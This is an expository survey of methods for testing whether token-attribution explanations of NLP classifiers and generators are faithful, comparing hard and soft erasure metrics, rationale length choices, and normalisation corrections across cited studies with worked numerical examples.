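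Diagnosticity, the rate at which a score ranks a real attribution above a random one, tended to fall as the rationales got longer. On the two datasets of short texts, it first rose and then fell. Zhao and Aletras explain that beyond a certain length, a random rationale also contains enough information for the prediction, so a real one is less likely to score higher.

The scores alone may not be enough to choose a length. On MultiRC, rationales of 30 per cent had higher comprehensiveness and sufficiency than rationales of 20 per cent, but diagnosticity was lower. Zhao and Aletras conclude that the longer rationales are less trustworthy despite their higher scores, and that an optimal length is hard to define. They consider it an advantage that their soft scores don't require a length.

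The five-token example suggests that diagnosticity may also fall because the test becomes less sensitive at greater lengths. A is exactly correct, yet its comprehensiveness beats that of a random attribution 80 per cent of the time at k = 1, 90 per cent at k = 2 and k = 3, 80 per cent at k = 4, and never at k = 5, where both remove the whole text. These rates depend on the number of possible selections, which is 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 respectively. Lower diagnosticity at a greater length therefore does not show that the longer rationale is less faithful. The practical conclusion still holds, because the length with the highest score need not be the length at which the test works best.

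Diagnosticity and the win rate are almost the same calculation, since both count how often a real attribution beats a random one. Yet *ICE* treats a low figure as a fault in the attribution, while Zhao and Aletras treat it as a fault in the score. Either a bad attribution or an insensitive score would produce a low figure, so the figure alone doesn't show which one caused it.

### Agreement between attribution methods

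Length also affects how much attribution methods seem to disagree. Kamp and colleagues measured this with a score called agreement@k. For each token that at least one method selects, they compute the share of methods that select it, and they average these shares. With two methods, the score is 0.5 if their selections share no tokens and 1 if they are identical. In the five-token example, A and B score 0.5 at k = 1 and 1 at every greater length. A and C score 1 at k = 1 and k = 2, but 0.75 at k = 3.

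Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on e-SNLI and compared six attribution methods on its predictions. LIME and Partition SHAP, a Shapley method, agreed with each other most, especially when k, the number of tokens selected, was small. Agreement was lowest for pairs that included either a method that multiplies each gradient by its input or Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. For these pairs, agreement rose with k. Part of this rise is automatic, because any two selections become identical once k reaches the length of the text.

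Length also affected how well the methods matched human annotations. The perturbation methods matched them better at small k, while the gradient methods needed a larger k to reach a similar level. So studies that set k to 2 and to 10 may get different results for how much attribution methods disagree and which ones look most plausible.

None of this measures faithfulness, because agreement@k never runs the model on altered text. Two methods can agree perfectly on the wrong tokens.

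### Averaging over every length

One remedy is to test every length and average the results. In the five-token example, the average comprehensiveness is 0.64 for A and 0.60 for both B and C, so the average puts A first, which no single length could do. But B and C made different errors that happen to lower the average by the same amount, so the average can't be used to tell those errors apart. Publishing the score at each length would show the difference.

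Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found a further problem with such averages. The version of AOPC they use removes one token at a time, in order of attribution score, and averages the fall in the model's output over every step. The highest and lowest averages that any removal order could produce depend on the model, so the same average can be excellent for one model and poor for another.

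They illustrate this with two linear models that each take four features, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄.

Both models output 1.0, and the correct attribution for each is its list of coefficients. Removing the features of f₁ in the correct order lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For f₂ the cumulative drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both attributions are perfect, but the second scores higher because f₂ depends mostly on one feature. The correction by Carton and colleagues would not help, because it divides by the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty input, which is 1.0 for both models.

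Interactions between features have a similar effect. Edin and colleagues also built one model in which either of two features is enough to produce part of the output, and another in which both are needed. The best possible average was 0.60 for the first model and 0.925 for the second. In the first model, removing one feature of a pair changes nothing until the other is removed too, so even the best order of removal starts with a step that has no effect.

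Their solution is to rescale each average by its limits:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

For comprehensiveness, the best possible removal order then scores 1 and the worst scores 0 for any model. In the five-token example, the limits are 0.64 and 0.26, so A scores 1 and B and C both score 0.89.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up the order one token at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five partial orders was enough on most datasets, but news articles required 1,000. With five, the search took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for 512 tokens on a powerful graphics processor.

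The limits varied widely across real models. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so an average of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and low for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that had compared unnormalised averages across models, and they warn that those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

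Normalisation matters much less for comparing attribution methods on one model than for comparing models. On a single text, it subtracts the same constant from every method's score and divides by another, so it cannot change the order of the methods. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because the constants differ between texts. Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalisation, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are the same. Across five datasets of longer texts, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99 for rankings of attribution methods, but as low as 0.25 for rankings of models. They recommend normalising except when comparing methods within one model.

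Averaging over every length has another weakness on long texts, where most tokens may have no effect on the prediction. Suppose the five-token example had 95 more tokens that contributed nothing and that A and B both ranked last. Once a method has removed the few useful tokens, all its later steps give the same result, and these steps dominate the average. The gap between A and B would shrink from 0.04 to 0.002. Normalising with the new limits of 0.013 and 0.7445 would raise it only to about 0.003. Edin and colleagues use the same dilution to explain why normalisation changed their results less on long texts. The five percentages that DeYoung and colleagues used give more weight to the top of the ranking, but someone has to choose those percentages.

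### Choosing a length for each text

A second remedy lets k vary from one text to the next. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, argue that any fixed length will be too long for some texts and too short for others. Given a text and an attribution method, their procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the attribution scores and set an upper limit on the length, such as 20 per cent of the text.
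2. Mask the highest-scoring token, then the top two, and so on up to the limit.
3. Each time, measure how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those for the full text.
4. Choose the length at which they moved furthest.

They measure the movement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On long texts they mask 2 per cent of the tokens at a time, which makes the search about seven times faster.

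With a limit of 20 per cent, the average rationale length fell to 16 per cent on SST and on AG News, a dataset of news articles, and to 15 per cent on MultiRC. On Evidence Inference the limit was 10 per cent and the average was 7 per cent. These reductions amount to only about one token in short texts but roughly 15 in MultiRC.

The shorter rationales were usually less sufficient. For the best attribution method on each dataset, normalised sufficiency, where higher is better, fell from 0.68 to 0.61 on SST, from 0.37 to 0.30 on AG News, from 0.43 to 0.37 on Evidence Inference and from 0.12 to 0.11 on MultiRC. Comprehensiveness changed less. It rose from 0.42 to 0.46 on MultiRC and from 0.80 to 0.82 on Evidence Inference, but fell by 0.01 or 0.02 on SST and AG News.

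The gains in comprehensiveness are weak evidence that the new lengths are better, because the procedure chooses each length using nearly the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried choosing the length by the fall in the predicted class's probability, which is unnormalised comprehensiveness, and got almost the same results.

They extended the procedure to also choose, for each text, the attribution method and whether the rationale should be one continuous passage. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness was 0.46 when the procedure chose only the length, 0.62 when it also chose the method, and 0.69 when it made all three choices. Sufficiency, which the procedure does not optimise, fell from 0.11 to 0.07 and then 0.06. Searching over more options tends to find a higher value of whatever is being maximised, so these gains do not show that the explanations became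 more faithful.

In the five-token example, no token counts against the predicted class, so comprehensiveness never falls as k grows and the procedure would choose a long rationale. With a limit of three tokens, A and B would both get three. The procedure can choose a shorter rationale only if masking more tokens moves the prediction back towards the original. In a real model, this can happen because the extra tokens were evidence against the class or because tokens interact, and both of these bear on what the prediction depended on. It can also happen because the masked text is so unusual that the model behaves erratically, which is not evidence of that dependence.

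The upper limit also strongly affects the result. When Chrysostomou and Aletras doubled it, the average length of top-k rationales roughly doubled too, to 30 per cent on SST, 33 per cent on AG News, 29 per cent on MultiRC and 15 per cent on Evidence Inference. The procedure adapts to each text, but the average length still depends largely on a limit that someone has to choose.

A variable length can still be useful for display. In the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", a fixed length of 20 per cent selected only "incredibly". The flexible procedure, with a limit of 40 per cent, selected "incredibly dull", which is much easier to understand.

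### Counting the peaks

Kamp and colleagues propose a third remedy, which sets the length from the attribution scores without running the model again. They select the peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above the sentence average. The number of peaks is k, so k can differ between sentences and between methods.

On e-SNLI, counting peaks gave an average k of 4.5 for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while human annotators marked 4 tokens on average. It improved agreement mainly for the two methods that had agreed least with the others, and mainly over a very small fixed k. For the method that multiplies gradients by inputs, agreement@k was 0.10 higher than with k = 1 but only 0.02 higher than with k = 4. Neither of the two methods gained anything over a fixed k above 5. Kamp and colleagues suggest that counting peaks could estimate how many tokens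 people would mark when no annotations exist.

That is an estimate of what people prefer, and the rule is unsuitable for deciding how many tokens a prediction depended on. It takes word order into account even if the model does not. In the five-token example, A gives t1 and t2 scores of 0.40 and 0.20. If they are next to each other at the start of the text, only t1 is a peak. If t3 is between them, both are peaks, although the contributions and the prediction are unchanged. This assumes that the first token needs to beat only its one neighbour. Skipping the neighbours of a strong token may make a display less repetitive, but it can leave out tokens that mattered.

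Faithfulness is also harder to test when methods select different numbers of tokens, as in Sun's comparison of spans with single tokens. Removing each method's own peaks would delete 7.3 tokens per sentence for Integrated Gradients but only 4.5 for Partition SHAP, so a fair comparison would need random selections matched to each method's length.

In a follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tested the rule against a baseline of this kind. They shuffled each method's scores within each sentence and measured how well the peaks of the shuffled scores agreed with the real ones. A method should agree better with other methods than with a shuffled copy of itself, but Integrated Gradients had an agreement of 0.60 with its shuffled copy and 0.58 to 0.59 with other methods. Multiplying gradients by inputs gave a similar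 result, with 0.59 for the shuffled copy and 0.56 to 0.60 for other methods.

The trouble arose partly because the rule selected too many tokens for these two methods, and long selections overlap by chance. Kamp and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to the average of the positive scores only. The average k for Integrated Gradients fell from 7.3 to 3.5, the averages for all six methods lay between 3.3 and 4.6, and every method now passed the test. One reason they give for preferring this threshold is that it selects about as many tokens as people marked. Human annotations therefore still influence k, as they do in ERASER.

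Some of the disagreement between methods does not depend on length. Kamp and colleagues examined short noun phrases such as "a man" and found that a plain gradient method almost always selected the noun, while multiplying gradients by inputs selected the article about half the time. They cautiously argue that agreement between different methods is indirect evidence of faithfulness, much as a scientific finding gains support when different experiments confirm it. They acknowledge that the comparison is weaker for methods that work in similar ways. LIME and Partition SHAP, the pair that agreed most, both alter the input and observe the output, so they may share errors.

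## How can a score use every token in proportion to its importance?

Soft erasure removes part of every token, whereas the usual tests remove some tokens entirely and leave the rest intact. This is possible because a language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in BERT-base, one of the models Zhao and Aletras used). Soft erasure sets some of these numbers to zero, and the token's attribution score determines how many.

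### How soft erasure works

The procedure for one text has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution scores and, if necessary, rescale them so that every score a lies between 0 and 1.
2. For each token, draw a random mask e with one entry for each number in the token's vector v. An entry is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply the vector by the mask, number by number, to get the altered vector v′ = v ⊙ e.
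4. Run the model on the altered text x′ and record p(x′), the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text.

The sufficiency test sets q = a, so it masks the lowest-scoring tokens most. The comprehensiveness test sets q = 1 − a, so it masks the highest-scoring tokens most. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 614 of its 768 numbers in the first test and about 154 in the second. If the attribution is faithful, the first test should change the prediction little and the second should change it a lot.

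Zhao and Aletras normalise the results in the same way as Carton and colleagues. N is again the fall in probability from the full text to an empty one, and their empty text is a sequence of zero vectors:

Soft-NS = (S − (1 − N)) / N, where S = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(x′)) and q = a

Soft-NC = max(0, p(x) − p(x′)) / N, where q = 1 − a.

NS and NC are the corresponding normalised scores with hard erasure. A higher value is better on all four.

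The masking is a special case of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Zhao and Aletras also tried adding random noise to the vectors and using the attribution scores to weaken the model's attention to each token. Dropout worked better, perhaps because the alternatives needed more tuning.

Attention weights already lie between 0 and 1, but gradient methods can produce negative or very large scores, which the first step has to rescale. The formulas work with any rescaling into that range, but the choice matters because larger scores leave more of the text in place in one test and less in the other.

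### Soft scores in the five-token example

The additive model needs one more rule before it can handle partly masked tokens. Suppose that a token that keeps a share q of its numbers adds q × c to the probability. For attribution A, the sufficiency test then preserves

0.40 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0 × 0 = 0.2125

of the total contribution of 0.75, so Soft-NS is 0.2125 / 0.75 = 0.283. The comprehensiveness test removes exactly the same amount, so Soft-NC is also 0.283.

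| Attribution | NS and NC at k = 2 | Soft-NS and Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.80 | 0.283 |
| B (swaps t1 and t2) | 0.80 | 0.230 |
| C (swaps t3 and t5) | 0.80 | 0.270 |

Soft erasure ranks A, the correct attribution, first, C second and B last, without anyone choosing a rationale length. C ranks above B because its errors are on tokens that contribute little. The comparison is fair because the scores of A, B and C have the same total. An incorrect attribution with larger scores could still rank above A.

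The values in the table are averages over the random masks. If every number in a token's vector carries an equal part of the token's contribution, a single draw for A has a standard deviation of about 0.01, almost as large as the gap between A and C. Huang and Chan use a single random entry for each token, which keeps or removes the token's whole vector. In the example, this raises the standard deviation to about 0.29, so a single draw would be almost useless for judging which attribution is better.

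### The argument for scoring the whole input

Zhao and Aletras give three objections to scoring only the top k tokens. This approach does not use differences in score between tokens in the rationale, it leaves out every token outside the rationale, and it requires a length that is hard to justify, as their analysis of individual lengths suggested. The five-token example supports the first two objections, since at k = 2 B's error lies inside the rationale and C's lies outside it.

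They extend the first complaint to most other existing tests, saying that even those that use the full ranking ignore relative importance. This claim is too broad, because monotonicity, one of the tests that Chan and colleagues compared, changes when the scores change and the ranking stays the same.

They also object that hard erasure treats each token as either in or out, citing Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. But Jacovi and Goldberg were asking for explanations to be scored by degree, and comprehensiveness already does that, even though it removes whole tokens.

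Zhao and Aletras also expect soft erasure to produce less unnatural, or out-of-distribution, input because it avoids masking whole tokens. They infer this partly from their results and do not measure how unusual the altered input is. A vector with half its numbers set to zero still does not correspond to any word the model has seen, and a token with a score of 0 still loses its entire vector in the sufficiency test.

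#### Evenly spread scores

Their argument is strongest when an attribution gives nearly equal scores to all tokens. If the model does weigh all tokens about equally, any short rationale would misrepresent it. Suppose ten tokens each add 0.075 to the probability. A 20 per cent rationale would contain two of them and account for only a fifth of the prediction, and it would suggest to a reader that those two mattered more than the other eight.

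Hard erasure cannot reward the correct attribution here for showing that the tokens matter equally. Removing any two tokens lowers the probability by 0.15, so a random attribution gets the same score. The tie is right in one sense, because all two-token rationales are equally good.

Zhao and Aletras illustrate this with a news article about the American softball team at the Athens Olympics, for which Integrated Gradients gave many tokens very similar scores. They compare a real attribution with a random one for this article and two other texts.

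| Text | Attribution | NC | NS | Soft-NC | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial abstract | DeepLift | 0.813 | 0.159 | 0.984 | 0.904 |
| | Random | 0.853 | 0.116 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Film-review sentence | Input × gradient | 0.131 | 0.743 | 0.339 | 0.975 |
| | Random | 0.097 | 0.787 | 0.101 | 0.557 |
| News article | Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.016 | 0.997 | 0.962 |
| | Random | 0.194 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.315 |

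On the news article, the hard scores hardly differ and slightly favour the random attribution, while the soft scores strongly favour Integrated Gradients. The additive version of the case gives reason for caution, because with ten equal contributions, Soft-NC and Soft-NS both equal the average attribution score, no matter how the scores are distributed over the tokens. A gap as large as 0.997 to 0.003 could then only come from the size of the scores. In a real model, it could also come from interactions between tokens, and the example does not show which is the cause.

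In the clinical abstract, DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on an empty input, selected the drug name "aliskiren" repeatedly, along with words such as "from" and "in". The random rationale contained fewer repetitions. Zhao and Aletras suggest that it may therefore have carried more varied information, which would explain why it did better on NC. Soft erasure avoids this problem because it uses all the tokens, including those that the repeated words pushed out of the rationale.

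### The main experiment

To test the new scores more broadly, Zhao and Aletras measured their diagnosticity against random attributions. They used BERT for SST and AG News, RoBERTa for MultiRC, and SciBERT (a version of BERT trained on scientific text) for Evidence Inference. They trained each model five times from different random starting points. The real attributions came from attention, attention scaled by its gradients, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. They used the AOPC versions of the hard scores.

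| Dataset | Average length (words) | NC | Soft-NC | NS | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 18 | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| Evidence Inference | 363 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| MultiRC | 305 | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Mean | | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft scores had higher diagnosticity on average, and the difference was statistically significant. However, Soft-NC did worse on MultiRC and Soft-NS did worse on AG News. (The paper's text swaps these two exceptions, but its tables are clear.) Across the 20 combinations of dataset and attribution method, Soft-NC beat NC in 13, lost in 6 and tied in 1, while Soft-NS beat NS in 15 and lost in 5. The largest and most consistent gains were on Evidence Inference, where both soft scores did better for all five methods.

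The choice between hard and soft erasure also affected which attribution method looked best. Under Soft-NC, DeepLift's attributions beat random ones more often than any other method's, at a rate of 0.561. Under NC, DeepLift's rate was only 0.372, the second lowest of the five methods, and Integrated Gradients had the highest, at 0.428.

Zhao and Aletras note that the soft scores varied less between attribution methods than the hard scores did, and take this as a sign of robustness. On AG News, the diagnosticity of Soft-NC ranged from 0.640 to 0.658 across the five methods, and that of Soft-NS from 0.283 to 0.302. The corresponding ranges for the hard scores were 0.314 to 0.512 and 0.256 to 0.465. The smaller variation could also mean that the soft scores are less sensitive to the attributions. The five methods work quite differently and often disagree, so one would expect some of them to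 beat random scores more often than others. Across datasets, however, the soft scores varied more than twice as much as the hard ones.

### Why three of the four means are below one half

Only Soft-NC has a mean diagnosticity above 0.5. A score that did not depend on the attributions and never produced a tie would rate the real attribution higher half the time, so a mean below 0.5 looks worse than guessing.

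Ties complicate this reading because diagnosticity counts them as failures. If about 21 per cent of the comparisons were ties, a diagnosticity of 0.394 would mean that real attributions beat random ones as often as they lost to them. The equivalent share is about 30 per cent for NS and 8 per cent for Soft-NS. With fewer ties than that, random attributions won more often than real ones. Zhao and Aletras do not report the number of ties.

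The most puzzling figure is 0.294, for Soft-NS on AG News, where random attributions would be slightly ahead even if 40 per cent of comparisons were ties. On the same dataset Soft-NC reached 0.649, its best result. Zhao and Aletras describe this as a trade-off and suggest, without testing the idea, that the larger training sets of AG News and MultiRC may make the models more sensitive to task-specific words.

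Chan and colleagues had found much higher diagnosticity for hard erasure. Both studies used BERT-base on SST and AG News and averaged over the same five lengths, so their results can be compared fairly closely. Comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 75.4 per cent on SST and 74.2 per cent on AG News in the earlier study, against 40.9 and 41.6 per cent for NC in the later one. Chan and colleagues did not normalise their scores, and some of their attribution methods alter the input, which may help those methods on a test that also alters it. Neither paper isolates the cause of the gap.

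In the 2023 experiment, Soft-NC beat the normalised form of comprehensiveness under the same conditions. Zhao and Aletras did not compare it with the raw form or with monotonicity, both of which had reached over 73 per cent in the earlier study, so the experiment cannot establish whether Soft-NC is better than either. A diagnosticity of 0.529 is also low, because the score failed to rank the real attribution higher in nearly half of the comparisons. All the models were small classifiers, with little more than 100 million parameters each, and all the texts were in English.

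### Soft erasure for generated text

A classifier chooses between a few classes, but a text-generating model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Zhao and Shan (2024) adapted the soft scores to text generation in *ReAGent*. They first treated the next token as the predicted class. This often failed because that token's probability fell almost to zero whatever they masked, so different attributions got nearly the same score.

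They therefore compared the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary before and after masking. If P is the original set of probabilities and P′ is the set after masking, the Hellinger distance between them is

H(P, P′) = (1/√2) × √(Σ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)²),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and can be at most 1. With P₀ for the probabilities after an input of zero vectors, the new scores are

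Soft-NS = max(0, H(P, P₀) − H(P, P′)) / H(P, P₀)

Soft-NC = H(P, P′) / H(P, P₀).

As before, the masks keep high-scoring tokens in the first formula and remove them in the second. For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens with original probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If masking changes these to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the distance from the original is 0.216. If a zero input gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the distance is 0.378, so Soft-NC is 0.216 / 0.378 = 0.57.

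The original Soft-NC rises only if the predicted class becomes less likely, whereas the Hellinger distance rises with any change in the probabilities. An attribution can therefore score well for finding tokens that made the model *less* confident in the word it chose.

#### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan used these scores to evaluate ReAGent, their own attribution method. ReAGent repeatedly replaces random parts of the text with words suggested by RoBERTa and raises the scores of the replaced tokens when the original next token becomes less likely. They compared it with seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The three tasks were completing a passage with a word related to an earlier one, answering questions about a short story, and continuing a biography. They reported the logarithm of the ratio between each method's score and the score of a random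 attribution, so 0 means no better than random.

ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons by task or by model. Among the three tasks, its largest lead was on the first, where it had a Soft-NC of 5.40 and Integrated Gradients came second with 1.87. If the logarithm is natural, 5.40 means that ReAGent's score was about 220 times the random attribution's. Since the Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, the random attribution must have had almost no effect on the model's probabilities. That makes it a weak baseline, and part of ReAGent's lead may reflect how little the random attribution masked.

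Rationales for the same task can also be checked against a known answer. Each passage contains a word that points to the completion, such as "Japan" for "Tokyo", and an unrelated, distracting sentence. Zhao and Shan turned each attribution into a rationale and counted how often the rationale contained the right word and how often it avoided the distracting sentence. On the smallest GPT model, ReAGent's rationales contained the right word in 93.0 per cent of cases and avoided the distracting sentence in 71.0 per cent. The corresponding figures for attention were 93.6 and 70.7 per cent.

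The two methods were thus almost identical on this check, but on the same model and task, ReAGent had a Soft-NC of 4.01 and attention had −0.23, which is slightly worse than random. The check is imperfect because it uses rationales, and a separate search procedure set their length. It also does not test the scores of the remaining tokens. Even so, ReAGent was not clearly better at finding the word that mattered, despite its much higher Soft-NC.

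Soft erasure also needs access to the token vectors, so it can't check explanations of models whose internals are hidden. ReAGent can produce such explanations because it needs only the probabilities that a model outputs, and hard erasure can still check them because it only requires submitting a different text.

#### Noiser

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) used the same scores on newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its method adds noise to one token's vector at a time, small enough that the model's answer stays the same, and scores the token by how much the probability falls. The paper added the logarithms for Soft-NS and Soft-NC to get a single faithfulness score. Noiser had the best average on all three tasks. On a set of factual statements to complete, it scored 1.81, and the best of nine other methods scored 0.59.

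Adding the two scores can hide a failure on one of them. On the passage-completion task with Qwen2-1.5B, Noiser had the highest total of any method, 3.18, made up of 4.14 for Soft-NC and −0.96 for Soft-NS. Masking the tokens that Noiser scored highly changed the output a great deal, but keeping those tokens preserved the output less well than a random attribution did.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also had a larger language model guess the missing completion of each factual statement from the top-ranked half of its words. It guessed correctly for 51 per cent of statements with words chosen by occlusion, which removes parts of the input in turn, and for 45 per cent with words chosen by Noiser. They call this a test of plausibility, so it does not contradict the faithfulness results, but it shows that the method with the best soft scores does not necessarily select the most informative words.

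### Hard and soft scores side by side

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more direct comparison in *Disagreeing Rationales*, a study of hate-speech detection. They calculated hard and soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the same models. They used one dataset of English posts and one of Portuguese comments, in which several annotators had marked the words that justified their labels. Their attribution scores were the models' own attention weights.

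They trained BERT models in two main ways. With masked rationale prediction (MRP), the model first learns to fill in hidden parts of the human rationales and then learns to classify posts. With supervised rational attention (SRA), the model learns at the same time to classify posts and to attend to the words that people marked. The training rationales came in several forms. Majority rationales contain the words that most annotators marked, union rationales contain every word that anyone marked, and graded rationales give each word a value based on how many annotators marked it.

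The table shows the best model on each measure. The scores are not normalised, so lower is better for sufficiency.

| Dataset | Measure | Best with hard erasure | Best with soft erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Comprehensiveness | MRP, majority (0.479) | MRP, majority (0.652) |
| English | Sufficiency | SRA, graded (−0.033) | MRP, graded (0.092) |
| Portuguese | Comprehensiveness | SRA, majority (0.454) | MRP, union (0.606) |
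| Portuguese | Sufficiency | SRA, majority (−0.036) | MRP, union (0.082) |

The same model scored best under both kinds of erasure in only one of four cases. In English, the model with the best soft sufficiency had the worst hard sufficiency of all ten, at 0.293. Across models, the correlation between hard and soft comprehensiveness was 0.41 in English and 0.01 in Portuguese. For sufficiency it was −0.46 and −0.21, so models that did better on one version tended to do somewhat worse on the other. With only about ten models per dataset, none of these correlations is reliably different from zero, but they show no sign of the close agreement expected from two measures of the same property.

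One possible reason is that SRA models concentrated their attention on a few words, while MRP models spread it more widely. A short list of words represents concentrated attention well, so hard erasure may suit SRA. When attention is widely spread, hard erasure discards more of the information that soft erasure uses.

The study differs from the earlier experiments in two ways that affect the comparison. First, Muscato and colleagues multiplied each token's whole vector by its score, or by one minus its score for comprehensiveness, instead of using random masks. In the additive example this gives the same averages as random masking with no noise, but a real network may react differently to a shortened vector than to one with missing numbers. Second, each row of their results belongs to a different model, so a difference in score may come from how the model reacts to erasure rather than from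 its explanations. Edin and colleagues' warning about comparing unnormalised scores across models applies to both the hard and the soft scores. Because no correct attribution is known for any of these models, we cannot tell from the disagreement whether the hard or the soft scores identified the more faithful explanations.

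## What do scores over all tokens reward?

Soft scores use every token, but they also reward an attribution simply for having large scores. If a token in the additive model has an attribution score a and a true contribution c, the average fall in probability in the comprehensiveness test is

expected soft comprehensiveness = the sum of a × c over all tokens.

Attribution A, the correct one, gets 0.2125. An attribution that gives every token a score of 0.9 gets 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, although it does not distinguish between the tokens. The formula does not penalize a high score on a useless token, because a × 0 is 0 whatever a is. Soft sufficiency has the same weakness, since large scores keep more of the text in place.

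### Random scores that beat real ones

Huang and Chan found this problem in real models. They measured the retained share, the expected fraction of the input that remains after soft erasure. In the sufficiency test, this share equals the average attribution score, so two methods with different averages give the model different amounts of text.

The table shows Huang and Chan's results for film reviews from the IMDb dataset and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Value Zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention. The last two columns give the results after a correction, which the next part explains. These corrected scores are areas under a curve, so only their order is comparable with the uncorrected scores.

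| Attribution | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC | Corrected Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.592 | 0.420 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 | 0.603 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 | 0.585 | 0.410 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.570 | 0.402 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.574 | 0.404 |
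| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.568 | 0.399 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.590 | 0.437 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 | 0.551 | 0.412 |

Random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. Across the eight rows, the rank correlation between the number of words kept and Soft-NS is about 0.8. After the correction, random scores fell from second place to last on sufficiency, while attention rose from seventh to first and Value Zeroing from last to second.

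The evidence is weaker for Soft-NC. Random scores removed more than four times as many words as Integrated Gradients, yet both had a Soft-NC of 0.005. Huang and Chan conclude that higher values of both metrics reflect the number of words involved, but this table shows that clearly only for sufficiency.

### Holding the retained share fixed

The correction makes every method keep the same expected amount of text:

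1. Choose a target for the retained share, such as 0.5.
2. Raise all of the attribution's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals the target.
3. Run the soft tests with the new scores, and average the results over 15 random masks.
4. Repeat this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, and summarise the results by the area under the curve.

A power below 1 raises scores that lie between 0 and 1, and a power above 1 lowers them, without changing their order. Attribution A has an average score of 0.15. Raising this average to a target of 0.5 requires a power α of about 0.25, which turns A's scores into 0.80, 0.67, 0.56, 0.47 and 0. Scores of exactly 0 stay at 0 under any positive power, so A cannot reach a target above 0.8 unless its zero is first replaced with a small positive number.

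The masks work in the opposite direction in the comprehensiveness test, so the target is the share of the text that the test removes. A target of 0.6 leaves 40 per cent of the text.

Huang and Chan applied the corrected scores to five datasets with the Llama model and a Mistral model of similar size. Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC with both models, at 0.919 for Llama and 0.520 for Mistral. DeepLift came second with 0.887 and 0.517. Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, where it scored 2.398 and DeepLift scored 2.228. Soft-NC can exceed 1 when a partly masked text changes the model's output more than an input of zero vectors does, and these large values dominate the average. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention would both average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. No method clearly led on Soft-NS.

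Random scores remained hard to beat on comprehensiveness. With Llama, they averaged 0.779, higher than attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent. With Mistral on SST-2, they had the highest Soft-NC. On sufficiency, however, every real method beat them on average.

Huang and Chan also conclude that the methods beat random scores only when the retained share is above about one half. For Llama on SST-2, most methods beat random on sufficiency at shares between 0.5 and 0.65, and some beat it on comprehensiveness from 0.6 upwards. They suggest this may be because the model needs a lot of context to do the task at all, or because the attributions rank their top tokens in the wrong order.

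The additive example supports their choice of explanations. In it, random scores get an average normalised score equal to the target, and A does better at every target it can reach. At a target of 0.15, for instance, A gets 0.28. So if a real method does worse than random scores at small shares, either it has made errors or the model's tokens interact.

Zhao and Shan found ReAGent best in almost all of their uncorrected comparisons, but its average corrected Soft-NS was the lowest of all the real methods on both models. ReAGent was also close to random in a test that used only the order of its scores. Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings to save computation and used newer models, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also relied on uncorrected soft scores when they compared Noiser with other methods, so differences in average score may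 have affected that ranking too.

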